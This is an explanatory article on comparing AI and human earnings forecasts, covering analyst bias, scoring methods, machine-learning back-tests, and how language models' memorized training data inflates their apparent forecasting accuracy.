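# What AI in financial analysis shows about trusting AI judgment

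## How earnings forecasts are made, scored and tested

Financial analysis is the study of a company's accounts, business and prospects to judge what its shares or debts are worth. Much of it is forecasting profit. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes forecasts of what companies will earn, along with advice to buy, hold or sell their shares. The usual forecast is of earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Large US companies report their earnings every quarter, so a forecast for the coming quarter can be checked within months. Few other expert fields produce so many dated, numerical judgments that anyone can check so soon, and researchers have used them to compare people with machines since the 1970s. Early machine forecasts came from formulas that extrapolated past earnings, and analysts were generally more accurate. Today's come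 from statistical models that learn patterns from thousands of companies, or from language models such as GPT, which learn from text.

AI forecasts can be compared with those of a large number of human analysts. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, counted 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses who forecast the earnings of 8,441 US companies between 1983 and 2000. An analyst covered about nine companies a year, usually in one industry. Analysts forecast earnings from the next quarter to five years ahead, but forecasts beyond two years are less common.

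### The consensus

Investors usually look at the consensus, the average of analysts' current forecasts for one company and period, rather than at a single analyst's forecast. The financial press reports a company's results as a "beat" or a "miss" against the consensus. Data vendors compile it, and two of them, I/B/E/S and FactSet, supply many of the figures researchers and journalists use.

I/B/E/S uses discretion in deciding which forecasts to average. It tells its customers that it drops stale forecasts, which analysts have not updated since a major event such as an earnings report, and forecasts that rest on a different accounting basis from the majority's. Zachary Kaplan, Xiumin Martin and Yifang Xie checked this against the data, and their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check* reports that I/B/E/S kept about half of the stale forecasts. I/B/E/S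 also told the researchers that it judges the quality of forecasts case by case, with input from the companies concerned. Companies like a low consensus because it is easier to beat, and I/B/E/S was about ten times as likely to remove an optimistic forecast when the removal would let the company meet or beat the average of the rest. Even so, the removals made the consensus more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that companies have to deal with I/B/E/S repeatedly, so they mostly point to optimistic forecasts that really are poor. A machine tested against the analysts' consensus is therefore compared with an edited average, which is probably somewhat harder to beat than an average of the raw forecasts.

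### Which earnings?

US companies must report earnings under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish an adjusted, or non-GAAP, figure that leaves out items they regard as one-off or unrelated to daily operations. Supporters say the adjusted figure better reflects how the ongoing business is doing. Critics say it has no standard definition, so companies can leave out whatever makes them look bad.

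The choice of earnings measure can decide who forecast well. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported GAAP earnings of $9.11 a share for the second quarter, against a consensus forecast of $2.88. The reported figure included a net gain of $98 billion, mostly from a rise in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies (Butters, 2026, *Alphabet Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level Since 2021*). Some analysts put earnings without the gain at $2.85 a share, three cents below the consensus.

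FactSet, where Butters works, scores each company on the basis used by most of the analysts who cover it, which is GAAP for Alphabet and adjusted earnings for the chipmaker NVIDIA. *“Mag 7” and Other 493 S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Highest Earnings...* (Butters, 2026) gives NVIDIA's first-quarter earnings as $1.87 adjusted and $2.39 under GAAP. A model that learned from GAAP accounts and forecast $2.39 would be 52 cents out on FactSet's basis, even though its GAAP forecast was exactly right. The mismatch can also count against analysts. Portrait Analytics, which sells AI research tools, raised this problem in *AI vs Humans* when discussing a well-known 2024 paper in which GPT outdid analysts. As far as the company could tell, the test used GAAP results, while the analysts had mostly been forecasting adjusted earnings.

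Analysts of the same company do not always forecast the same measure of earnings. *Filling in the GAAPs in Individual Analysts' Street Earnings Forecasts* links some of their disagreement to this difference, and finds that those who forecast adjusted earnings are relatively more accurate. Share counts can also change. If a company splits each share in two between the forecast and the report, earnings per share halve, and a researcher who misses the split will record a large error even if the forecast was accurate. A fair comparison between analysts and a machine needs the same earnings measure and share count on both sides, and forecasts from the same date, since a machine run a month after the analysts published has an extra month of news.

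### Why analysts' forecasts lean

Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to start too high and end up too low just before results are published. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) found that the forecasts are too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they look. According to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026), 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported third-quarter results by mid-November beat the consensus, against a five-year average of 78%. If the final consensus were unbiased, companies would beat it about half the time.

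One explanation is that analysts bias their forecasts to keep their access to managers. Managers who want to sell some of their own shares gain from high forecasts early on and low ones just before the results, because beating the forecasts lifts the share price. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, sorted analysts by whether their first and last forecasts for a period were above or below the eventual result. Those who began high and ended low were more accurate than other analysts, and their employers were less likely to fire them. The link was stronger where insiders sold heavily and where earnings were hard to predict, which fits the idea that managers rewarded these analysts with private information. The evidence is indirect, though. These analysts were also more experienced and worked for larger brokers, which may explain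 some of their accuracy. Ke and Yu also counted an exactly right final forecast as a low one, which may overstate the group's accuracy. Their data stop in June 2000, before a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred companies that October from giving important information only to selected people.

Optimistic forecasts help banks earn fees for selling companies' new shares (underwriting) and help brokers earn commissions when clients trade. Hong and Kubik could not see what analysts earned, so they tracked moves between less and more prestigious brokerage houses. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up. Optimism also seems to have helped. Among equally accurate analysts, those who mostly forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. For analysts who covered companies their employer had underwritten, accuracy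 protected less against a move down and optimism protected more.

In 2003 and 2004 twelve investment banks settled charges with regulators over research that had flattered their banking clients, and accepted special restrictions. In December 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed to end the remaining restrictions, partly because a general rule now covers the same conflicts of interest, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Robert Cook, who heads the industry regulator FINRA, defends the change in *Time to Move On*, pointing out that FINRA's rule applies to more than 250 firms beyond the original group and forbids bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay.

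Such rules do not address an analyst's hopes for the next job. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports that analysts who cover banks made a more optimistic first forecast of the year, and a more pessimistic last one, for banks that might one day hire them. The pattern grew stronger after the settlement.

Incentives may not explain all of the upward lean. Analysts may sincerely believe in the companies they choose to follow, or they may stop updating their forecasts when the news turns bad, leaving old, high numbers in place. Van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on the cause. Caution is another possible cause. Portrait Analytics reports hearing from sell-side analysts that "we don't want to stray too far from management guidance", meaning the company's own published forecast. All this limits what we can conclude when a machine beats analysts' published forecasts, because those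 forecasts are partly shaped by professional considerations and may differ from the analysts' private estimates.

### What analysts add

Analysts also bring information that a model may lack. van Binsbergen and colleagues write an analyst's forecast as a sum:

forecast = public signals + private signals + bias

The public signals include past earnings, share prices and economic growth, each with some weight. The private signals are whatever the analyst has learned from customers, suppliers, visits or long experience of the industry. A model that works from accounts and economic statistics uses only the public signals. If researchers also give it the analysts' forecasts, it receives public signals, private signals and bias mixed together, and it can learn to subtract the predictable part of the bias. This part, called the conditional bias, is the error that someone could have foreseen from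 information available at the time.

The researchers found that analysts' forecasts remained among the most useful inputs even beside dozens of financial ratios, so analysts' private information does add predictive value. When a model that uses these forecasts beats the analysts, a combination of machine and human has beaten the human alone. In theory, given enough data, the combination should never do worse than the analysts, because an ideal model could copy their forecasts and ignore the other inputs. Beating the analysts without using their forecasts is harder.

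### Keeping score

The standard score is the absolute error divided by the share price:

score = |forecast − actual EPS| ÷ share price

Suppose a share costs $40, the consensus forecast for its EPS is $2.00, a machine forecast is $2.08, and the company reports $2.06. The consensus missed by 6 cents, or 0.15% of the share price, and the machine missed by 2 cents, or 0.05%. The consensus was too low and the machine too high, but both errors are scored as absolute values. Otherwise, a forecaster's overestimates and underestimates would cancel out when averaged across many companies.

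Dividing the forecast error by the share price makes errors comparable between a $40 share and a $400 share, and it avoids dividing by earnings, which can be close to zero or negative. The price should date from before the forecast, since a later price may already reflect the result. However, the same mistake about the business looks smaller when investors value the company highly. A 6-cent miss is 0.15% of a $40 share price but only 0.06% of a $100 one.

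van Binsbergen and colleagues use the same scale to measure bias before the result is out, by subtracting the machine forecast from the analysts' forecast and dividing by price. In the example that gives −0.2%, a sign that the consensus was too low. It was, by 0.15%. The measure is only as good as the machine forecast inside it.

With many companies, someone has to choose how to sum up the scores, and the choice can change the winner. Here are invented errors for five companies, in percent of share price:

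| Company | Consensus | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The machine has the lower mean error and comes closer for three of the five companies. The consensus has the lower median, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. If the machine had missed company E by 1.55% instead of 0.55%, its mean error would rise to 0.49%, far above the consensus's, but its median and its three wins would not change. The share of wins doesn't measure how large a forecaster's errors were when it lost, and a few large errors may largely determine the mean.

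Real earnings seasons contain companies like E. FactSet calculated that S&P 500 earnings for the second quarter of 2026 were 29.2% above estimates. Without Alphabet and Amazon, which both had large investment gains, they were 10.9% above. Studies often trim extreme values for this reason, and readers should check whether a study did so for both sides.

Some studies score only whether a forecast correctly predicts that earnings will rise or fall. These scores need a baseline for comparison. Portrait Analytics notes that analysts in the 2024 GPT paper predicted the direction correctly about 53% of the time, while a rule that always predicted growth would have been correct 55% of the time.

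### Kinds of test

A back-test applies a forecasting method to past data as if someone had used it then. It can cover decades and thousands of companies with little effort, but knowledge of the outcomes can distort the results. Researchers may pick variables that they already know worked, and a language model's training text may include the outcomes. Van Binsbergen and colleagues show the effect of the first problem on an earlier method for predicting share returns from analysts' errors, which relied on variables with a proven record and lost most of its success after the 2000s.

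In a live test, the forecaster records each forecast before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot leak into the forecast. Live tests are slow, and a few quarters of results may reflect only one kind of market.

Natural experiments use an event that affected some people and not others, such as a bank giving its analysts an AI tool that rivals lack. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. If errors fall by 0.05 points at the bank and 0.02 points elsewhere, the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.03 points. This can show the tool's effect in real work, provided that errors in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which nobody can observe directly.

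In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as seeing machine advice or not. This gives the cleanest evidence of cause, but the stakes are usually small and the participants often are not analysts. In a simulation, artificial traders or forecasters interact under rules the researchers choose. It can show what those rules would lead to, including events too rare or dangerous to stage, but it cannot show that real people follow the rules.

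### Four questions inside one

"Can we trust it?" is four questions when "it" is an AI forecaster, and good news on one is weak evidence about the others.

Is it accurate? Back-tests and live tests address this, with the scores above.

Reliance is how far a person follows a model's output, and it is appropriate when it matches how reliable that output is. Suppose three users get the same machine forecasts in the five-company example with the bad miss at E. A user who always follows the machine has a mean error of 0.49%, and one who ignores it has 0.30%. A user who can tell that E is a doubtful case, and uses the consensus only there, has 0.28%.

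Cook notes that SEC rules require analysts to certify their published research and to confirm that nobody paid them for a specific recommendation. A model can't certify anything, so a person or firm has to answer for its errors, and it may be unclear who that is.

Averaging analysts' forecasts into a consensus helps because analysts make different mistakes, some too high and some too low. If most analysts consult the same model, which researchers call monoculture, its mistakes go into most forecasts and averaging no longer removes them. Each analyst might still be more accurate than before.

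## Machine-learning forecasts tested on past earnings

The formulas that analysts generally beat in the 1970s and 1980s used only a company's own past results. The simplest, the random walk, takes the last reported figure as the forecast for the next one. Analysts had private information, and they also published later, when there was more news. Ham (2024), in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, tested the random walk on US companies from 1990 to 2020 and found it still less accurate than analysts. On average, its errors were larger than theirs by 1.87% of the share price for the next quarter (at an annual rate) and 1.21% for two years ahead. Later formulas added accounting data and share prices, but van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts beat the usual linear versions of these too.

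### How a random forest forecasts earnings

Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the formula with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A decision tree sorts companies into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, then forecasts each company's earnings as the average of the past cases in its group. In their example, the first question is whether a company's last earnings were above a certain cut-off. If the tree stopped there, it would forecast 6 cents a share for the 57% of cases at or below the cut-off and 73 cents for the other 43%. The tree then splits the low group again by past earnings and the high group by share price, and so on. At each step the computer tries many variables and cut-offs and keeps the question that reduces the squared error most.

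A single tree with many questions tends to fit the quirks of its training data, a fault known as overfitting. The forest reduces this problem by averaging 2,000 trees that differ from one another, so that many of their mistakes cancel. Each tree is trained on a random 1% of the data, with each question drawn from a random subset of the variables and at most seven questions in a row.

The inputs are a company's latest reported earnings, its share price and return, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy (growth in consumption, GDP and industrial production, and the unemployment rate) and analysts' forecasts. The economic figures come from a database that records what had been published by each date, so they exclude later revisions.

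The researchers retrained the forest as they moved through time. For each month from 1986 to 2019 they trained it on the most recent year of data, or two years for the two-year forecasts, and then forecast earnings that were still to come. Each horizon has more than a million forecasts, one per company and month. This table gives the errors in dollars per share:

| Horizon | Analysts' average overestimate | Analysts' mean squared error | Forest's mean squared error |
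|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | 0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The analysts' forecasts were too high on average, by about 10% at one quarter and 28% at two years. The two-year forecasts averaged $1.77, against actual earnings of $1.39. The forest's average error was close to zero at every horizon.

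The gain in accuracy is much smaller. The typical two-year miss, measured as the square root of the average squared error, falls from about $1.42 to $1.38, because most of the error on any one company comes from events that neither the analysts nor the forest could foresee. At the longer horizons, a cruder correction would have done as well. Subtracting 38 cents from every two-year forecast would have cut the analysts' squared error to about 1.86, slightly below the forest's. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody knew in 1986 that 38 cents was the right number, but it suggests that much of the forest's long-range advantage comes from removing a general optimism. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the flat correction gains almost nothing, so the forest must be finding something more specific.

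The analysts' forecast was the forest's most important input, with about 20% of the total importance, ahead of past earnings at 15% and the share price at 10%. The forest therefore corrects analysts' forecasts rather than replacing them, and it would lose its most important input if analysts stopped publishing.

### A leak in the back-test

The researchers used the random forest to track the analysts' conditional bias month by month. It peaked during the internet bubble of the early 2000s and again in the financial crisis. Companies with the highest conditional bias were also more likely to issue new shares, which suggests that managers knew the forecasts were too high and sold shares while the price was high.

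They also tested a trading strategy of buying the fifth of companies on which analysts were least optimistic relative to the forest and betting against the fifth on which analysts were most optimistic. It earned 1.54% a month beyond what standard measures of risk would explain, a very large return for this literature.

Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced this profit to look-ahead bias. The excess return disappeared when they removed the bias, and no other machine-learning model they tried restored it. Linear models forecast just as accurately and earned higher trading profits. *Expectations Matter*, a larger test of machine forecasts published in *Management Science*, cites a corrigendum that van Binsbergen and colleagues posted in January 2025.

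The forest's errors in the table come from the original paper, so they may make the forest look more accurate than it is. The column for analysts' optimism is more reliable because it compares analysts' forecasts with reported earnings and doesn't involve the forest.

The original paper said that its method avoided data leakage, but leaks can enter a back-test even when the model is retrained through time. For example, a researcher simulating a forecast made in January 2000 might train a model on the one-year forecasts of the previous twelve months. Most of the outcomes were not yet public, so if the data file includes them, the model is trained on information that was unavailable at the time. Ham's tests guard against this by training only on earnings that companies had announced by the month of the forecast.

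### Three thousand ways to build the model

Earlier studies disagreed on whether machines beat analysts at forecasting earnings. Ham and three co-authors suspected that the answer depended on technical choices each team had made differently, so for *Expectations Matter* they built every combination of the options they found in the literature and compared them all with analysts. In the published version, 80% of the machine forecasts fail to beat analysts. In the 2024 draft, a chapter of Ham's dissertation, nearly 90% of 3,024 models fail. The detailed figures below come from the draft.

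The score is the analysts' absolute error minus the machine's, as a percentage of the share price, so a positive score means the machine's forecast was closer. Quarterly errors are multiplied by four to put them on an annual scale.

By far the most important choice was the loss function, the measure of error that a model is trained to minimise. With squared errors, a $10 miss counts a hundred times as much as a $1 miss, so a few companies with extreme results can dominate the training. Models that minimised absolute errors scored 6.32 points better on average. That gap is roughly a year's earnings for the typical company, which earns about 6% of its share price annually. Ham reports that the same choices came out best when the score used squared errors, so the advantage does not appear to come from scoring by absolute error.

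Researchers tune a model's settings, such as the depth of a tree, by holding back some data and seeing which settings forecast it best. The standard method shuffles the data first, so a model can be trained on data from 2005 and tested on data from 2003. Keeping the data in time order improved the score by 1.47 points. Choices such as how often to refit the model or how many years of data to use made a difference of less than 0.3 points.

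Another 1.21 points came from changing the question. Instead of forecasting earnings, the model can forecast how wrong the analysts will be, and the researcher then adjusts the consensus. If the consensus is $2.00 and the model expects analysts to be 8 cents too high, the forecast is $1.92. The table compares this approach with two others, using the best version of each model:

| Horizon and model | Analysts' forecasts left out | Analysts' forecasts as inputs | Model forecasts the analysts' error |
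|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter, linear regression | −1.72 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Next quarter, random forest | −2.63 | −2.37 | 0.12 |
| Next quarter, boosted trees | −1.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Two years, linear regression | −0.46 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Two years, random forest | −0.56 | −0.45 | 0.37 |
| Two years, boosted trees | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The most accurate model, boosted trees, builds decision trees in sequence and trains each one on the errors of the earlier ones. For a $40 share, its best score corresponds to about 2 cents on next quarter's earnings and 24 cents on earnings two years out.

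When the researchers left analysts' forecasts out, no model matched analysts on the next quarter, and only boosted trees beat them at two years.

The random forest did badly even with analysts' forecasts among its inputs, a setup close to the one in van Binsbergen and colleagues' paper. An ideal model could copy those forecasts, but a tree probably copies them badly because it gives every company in a group the same number. A tree with seven levels of questions has at most 128 groups, so a company with a consensus forecast of $2.37 gets the same number as companies with similar forecasts. This coarseness matters less when the model only has to estimate the analysts' error, which is a much smaller number.

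### Which errors the best model corrects

According to *Expectations Matter*, most of the predictable errors relate to how wrong analysts were about the company before, how high their current forecast is, and the share price. Some of these relationships are nonlinear, which helps explain why boosted trees beat linear models.

Ham tested the importance of each input by removing them one at a time. Without the current analysts' forecast, the best model lost 44.5% of its lead at two years and 22.9% on the next quarter. Without the share price, it lost 22.9% of the two-year lead, and without the analysts' past errors, it lost 17.7% of the quarterly lead. Removing any other input reduced the lead by less than 10%. If analysts were overlooking information in the accounts, the financial ratios would be expected to matter most. Ham reads the fact that the analysts' own numbers predict their errors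 as a sign of bias. This result can't show whether the bias is psychological or comes from incentives.

Investors seem to know much of what machine forecasts add to analysts' forecasts. When a company reports earnings, its share price moves to the extent that the result surprises investors, so price moves show roughly what they had expected. Ham measured surprise against both the analysts' consensus and the best machine forecast, and estimated that investors' expectations gave the machine's figure about four times the weight of the analysts'. Investors may have arrived at similar numbers without running such models. They still relied too much on analysts, especially for companies with few institutional shareholders, and prices took up to nine months to correct.

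### A shrinking lead, except in small companies

The best model's advantage over analysts has narrowed, perhaps partly because analysts have improved. In two-year forecasts, the random walk trailed analysts by 0.52% of the share price in the 1990s and by 2.17% in the last decade of the data, even though its formula never changes. The wider gap could also mean that earnings have become harder to extrapolate, but the best model's smaller lead suggests that analysts now make fewer predictable errors. Ham thinks they may be using machine learning themselves, but calls the evidence circumstantial.

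In the ten years to December 2020, the best model was still more accurate than analysts, by about 1 cent per $10 of share price for next-quarter forecasts and 3.3 cents for two-year forecasts. Its lead dipped around the ends of recessions, probably because a model trained on the recent past forecasts a continued slump while analysts can see the recovery coming. Adding economic statistics to the inputs did not help.

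Company size made the largest difference. For the largest fifth of companies, which make up 87% of the market's value, the best model's lead was about 0.06% of the share price at both horizons, or 2 to 3 cents on a $40 share at two years. For the smallest fifth, it was 0.57% for the next quarter and 1.71% at two years, or 68 cents on a $40 share. Ham's explanation is that analysts take more care with large companies and near-term forecasts because their employers judge them mainly on those. The lead was also larger for companies with many lines of business or volatile shares. At two years, it was larger for companies that were raising a lot of outside money, which fits the earlier evidence that banks' hopes of underwriting fees encourage optimism. Next-quarter forecasts, where analysts have more reason to be accurate, showed no such effect.

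Ham found that adding analysts' forecasts to the boosted-tree model improved it most for the smallest companies. This improvement has stayed steady or risen slightly over the years, despite better data and computing. Analysts' forecasts for small companies seem to contain both more private information and more predictable error than those for large companies, and a model that receives them can use the information while correcting the error.

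### Choosing the winner afterwards

Anyone who tries 3,024 models on the same data will find some that beat analysts by luck. If none had a real advantage and each had an independent 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than analysts, about 76 would pass the test. A researcher who published only one of them would seem to have discovered something. Real models resemble one another, so the number is only illustrative, but the same risk arises when a team tries twenty versions and reports the last.

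The results in *Expectations Matter* are unlikely to be due to luck. Models consistently beat analysts if they used absolute errors, kept the data in time order and predicted the analysts' error, whatever their other settings. When Ham's team split the thirty years into decades, the same choices also worked best in each one.

The team still made those choices with hindsight. A forecaster in 1990 did not know which options would work best, and some did not yet exist. Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001, and boosted trees for regression date from about the same time. The back-test therefore shows that the errors were predictable in principle, but not that someone could have predicted them then.

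A stricter test is to settle on a model first, then score it once on later data. A student thesis, *Man vs. Machine* (2020), trained boosted trees on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested them on 2017 to 2019. The trees did not beat analysts on median percentage error. Three years is a short test, but the same family of model wins Ham's comparison, so the type of algorithm alone is a poor guide to how well a forecast will do.

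### Forecasting share prices instead

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" that forecasts target prices, meaning what a share will cost in twelve months. Its results often come up in discussions of earnings forecasts, but the researchers avoided earnings because managers have some discretion over the figures they report and may adjust them to meet analysts' forecasts. Share prices are harder for managers to influence, but they are also much harder to predict, and a good analyst can miss badly because the whole market fell.

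The data included 948,054 target prices from 11,341 analysts. The AI analyst combined several kinds of model and used company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, all dated before the human analyst's forecast. Its inputs did not include analysts' forecasts.

The model's forecast was closer than the analyst's 55.9% of the time between 2001 and 2018. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) gives 54.5%, so the figure changed between versions. The margin is modest either way, and the researchers write that they kept "training and improving the model" until they were confident that it could beat analysts. Because the overall win rate is partly a result they aimed for, the patterns within it are more informative.

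The researchers also asked how much of the machine's lead came from analysts' bias. They used machine learning to remove the predictable bias from the analysts' target prices and ran the contest again. The analysts' share of wins rose from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing about 69% of the gap to an even 50%. That leaves less than a third of the machine's lead to be explained by better processing of information.

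Analysts did better on companies that were small, thinly traded, close to financial distress or facing fast-changing competition, and on those whose value lay in intangible assets such as brands and patents. Analysts at large brokers also beat the machine more often. The machine did better when there was a lot of public information. The final version, which Cao and colleagues published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2024, keeps the main findings on intangibles, distress and the volume of information.

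In Cao and colleagues' tests, analysts beat the machine more often on small companies, while in Ham's tests the machine's lead is largest on small companies. The difference in what the machines forecast may matter, but the difference in their inputs is the more likely reason. Cao and colleagues' machine isn't given the analysts' forecasts, so it lacks any private information analysts have about a small company. Ham's best model starts from those forecasts.

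When Cao and colleagues added analysts' forecasts to their machine-learning model, the combined model beat the original in 55.8% of cases. Its effect on extreme errors, defined as those larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years, was more striking. It avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the original model's, and added few of its own. An investor who can absorb many small errors but not one very large one would probably value this more than a higher win rate.

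The analysts' contribution did not shrink when there was more public information, even though their own forecasts lose to the machine's in those cases. Analysts at small brokers added about as much as those at large ones. But a statistical model trained on thousands of past cases set the weight of each forecast. These results don't show whether a human analyst who sees the machine's forecast would weigh it equally well.

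The study found that analysts improved relative to the AI analyst as vendors began to sell new kinds of machine-processed data, such as satellite counts of cars outside shops, on the companies those analysts covered. The gains were mostly at brokers that had been hiring AI staff. This may be one reason the lead narrows in Ham's figures.

### Machines overreact too

A forecaster overreacts by changing a forecast more than the news justifies. If good news justifies raising an EPS forecast by 12 cents and an analyst raises it by 20, earnings will probably fall 8 cents short of the forecast. Economists have usually attributed this pattern to human psychology.

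*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) reports the same overreaction in machine forecasts of earnings. According to a co-author's account, UC Davis' *Machine Learning Algos vs. Wall Street Stock Analysts*, boosted-tree forecasts tended to be too high for companies that invest heavily, which have usually had good news. The researchers then reduced overfitting by lowering the learning rate, which limits how much each new tree can change the forecast, and the overreaction weakened.

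The November 2025 version of the paper develops this into a theory. Builders of forecasting models deliberately keep them from fitting every detail of past data, a practice called regularisation. This makes forecasts more accurate on new data but introduces some systematic error. Standard tests of rationality check for this kind of error, so a forecaster who does the best possible job with noisy data can fail them. In the data, the machine forecasts showed almost no bias one year ahead and strong overreaction two years ahead.

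The evidence on human analysts is less settled. According to the UC Davis account, analysts with machine-learning training overreacted less than others. According to the 2025 version, technically trained analysts shifted sharply towards overreaction after about 2013, when machine learning spread. The first finding compares groups and the second describes a change over time, so both could be true, but they suggest opposite effects of the training.

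The finding complicates Ham's reading of analysts' predictable errors as bias, since a careful forecaster with no psychology can make predictable errors too. It also matters for conditional bias, which measures analysts' forecasts against the machine's. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest had an average two-year error near zero, but it could still have overreacted, because the errors from forecasts that are too high after good news and too low after bad news cancel out. If analysts and the machine both overreact to the same good news, the difference between their forecasts will be small, and the measure will show little bias even when the analysts' forecast is far too high.

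## Language-model forecasts and whether the models already knew the answer

The models described so far learned from tables of past results, and researchers could choose which years to include. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, which its developer gathers up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. It can forecast a company's earnings without further training on earnings data, so it is much easier to use than a random forest. But its training text probably includes news stories about the results it has to predict in a back-test, and outside researchers can't remove those stories.

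### GPT-4 and the anonymous accounts

The best-known test is by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo two years of a company's balance sheets and three years of its income statements, and asked it to predict whether earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. To stop the model recognising the company, they removed the name, replaced the years with labels such as t and t−1, and put all the accounts in the same format. They gave it no news, share price or description of the business.

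When simply asked to predict the direction, GPT-4 was right 52% of the time. The researchers then wrote a longer prompt telling the model to act as a financial analyst and work in steps: describe notable changes in the accounts, write down the formulas for important ratios and calculate them, interpret the results, and only then predict. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised accuracy to 60%. The median analyst forecast was right 53% of the time in the month after the accounts came out and 57% of the time four to six months after, but by then analysts had seen more news.

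Earnings rose in 55.5% of all cases, so GPT-4 was also about 5 points more accurate than always predicting growth. It predicted a rise only 53% of the time, so it wasn't simply following that rule. Together, these figures imply that about 65% of its predicted rises and 55% of its predicted falls came true, each roughly 10 points better than chance.

Scoring only the direction can understate analysts' accuracy, because they forecast an amount. If a company earned $2.00 last year and $2.01 this year, an analyst who forecast $1.99 got the direction wrong but missed by only 2 cents. Analysts may also have been forecasting adjusted earnings while the test used GAAP results, as Portrait Analytics suspected.

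The comparison with other machines avoids both problems. The researchers trained a neural network, a model that learns complex patterns from examples, on the same two statements and retrained it every year on the previous five years of data. It was right 60.12% of the time, against GPT-4's 60.31%. That is impressive for GPT-4, which had seen no training examples of the task. A network given both the statements and GPT-4's written analysis was right 63.16% of the time. GPT-4 made relatively fewer mistakes than the specialised network on small and loss-making companies.

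The last full draft of the paper dates from November 2024. A policy brief on the same work by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev has been "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request, with no further explanation. *Caution Ahead* (2023) disputes this kind of result more generally, reporting that language models reason poorly with numbers and that look-ahead bias may account for a considerable share of their apparent success in finance.

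### Forecasting the amount

Language models look less impressive when they forecast how much a company will earn. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and co-authors in which GPT did worse than analysts. The 2025 version of that study gave GPT-4 the text of 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies, published before and after the model's cutoff of 30 April 2023, and asked for the actual EPS. GPT-4 came close to analysts only when it picked out the performance measures that analysts emphasise. A press release contains dozens of figures, and choosing the ones that matter for next year seems to be a large part of forecasting skill. GPT-4 was less accurate on releases published after the cutoff.

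*Beating the Machine* (Kuryłek, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 267 Polish companies. Professional analysts cover only about a fifth of the companies listed in Poland, so an automatic forecast would be more useful there than in the US. The prompt contained a company's past quarterly earnings per share and its official announcements. The model's forecasts were compared with a seasonal random walk, which repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier.

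Gemini had smaller errors than the simple rule when Kuryłek measured them in złoty, but larger errors on a percentage-based measure. A forecast of 0.10 złoty a share for a company that earns 0.02 is off by 400% but only 0.08 złoty, while a forecast of 9 złoty for a company that earns 10 is off by 10% but a whole złoty. Gemini therefore seems to have done better than the simple rule on companies with high earnings per share and worse on those with low ones. It didn't clearly win overall, even though the test years, 2017 to 2019, were long before its cutoff and look-ahead bias would have favoured it.

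### How memory inflates a back-test

Suppose a language model predicts the direction of earnings correctly 55% of the time when it has no memory of the outcomes. Researchers test it on 1,000 past cases, and it has memorized the results of 200. It gets those 200 right, along with 55% of the other 800, which is 440. Its score is 64%, well above the analysts'. On the next year's earnings, it has no memorized results to use, so it scores 55%.

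A model that otherwise did no better than always predicting growth would reach GPT-4's 60% accuracy if it had memorized about one result in nine. It wouldn't need to have memorized exact figures. A model trained on text about the collapse of air travel in 2020 can predict lower profits for any company whose 2019 accounts look like an airline's.

In July 2020 the US government announced a $765 million loan to Kodak to make drug ingredients, and the company's shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A back-test that shows this model the original headline and asks for a forecast may therefore measure only its memory of what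 happened.

Kodak is an extreme case, but models commonly remember ordinary data too. Gao and colleagues describe work in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked models for specific past values of economic and financial variables. The models often reproduced values from before their training cutoff almost exactly. Telling them to respect a historical date did not prevent this, and neither did hiding names.

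Researchers still use such instructions. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested trading agents, programs in which a language model decides whether to buy a share or bet against it, on news about companies. The prompt told the model not to use anything it knew about what happened after the decision. The agents' only advantage still came from what the model had memorized in training.

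### Testing after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its cutoff. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, so Kim and colleagues gave it the accounts for 2022 and asked about earnings for 2023. They report similarly strong results, though on a smaller sample.

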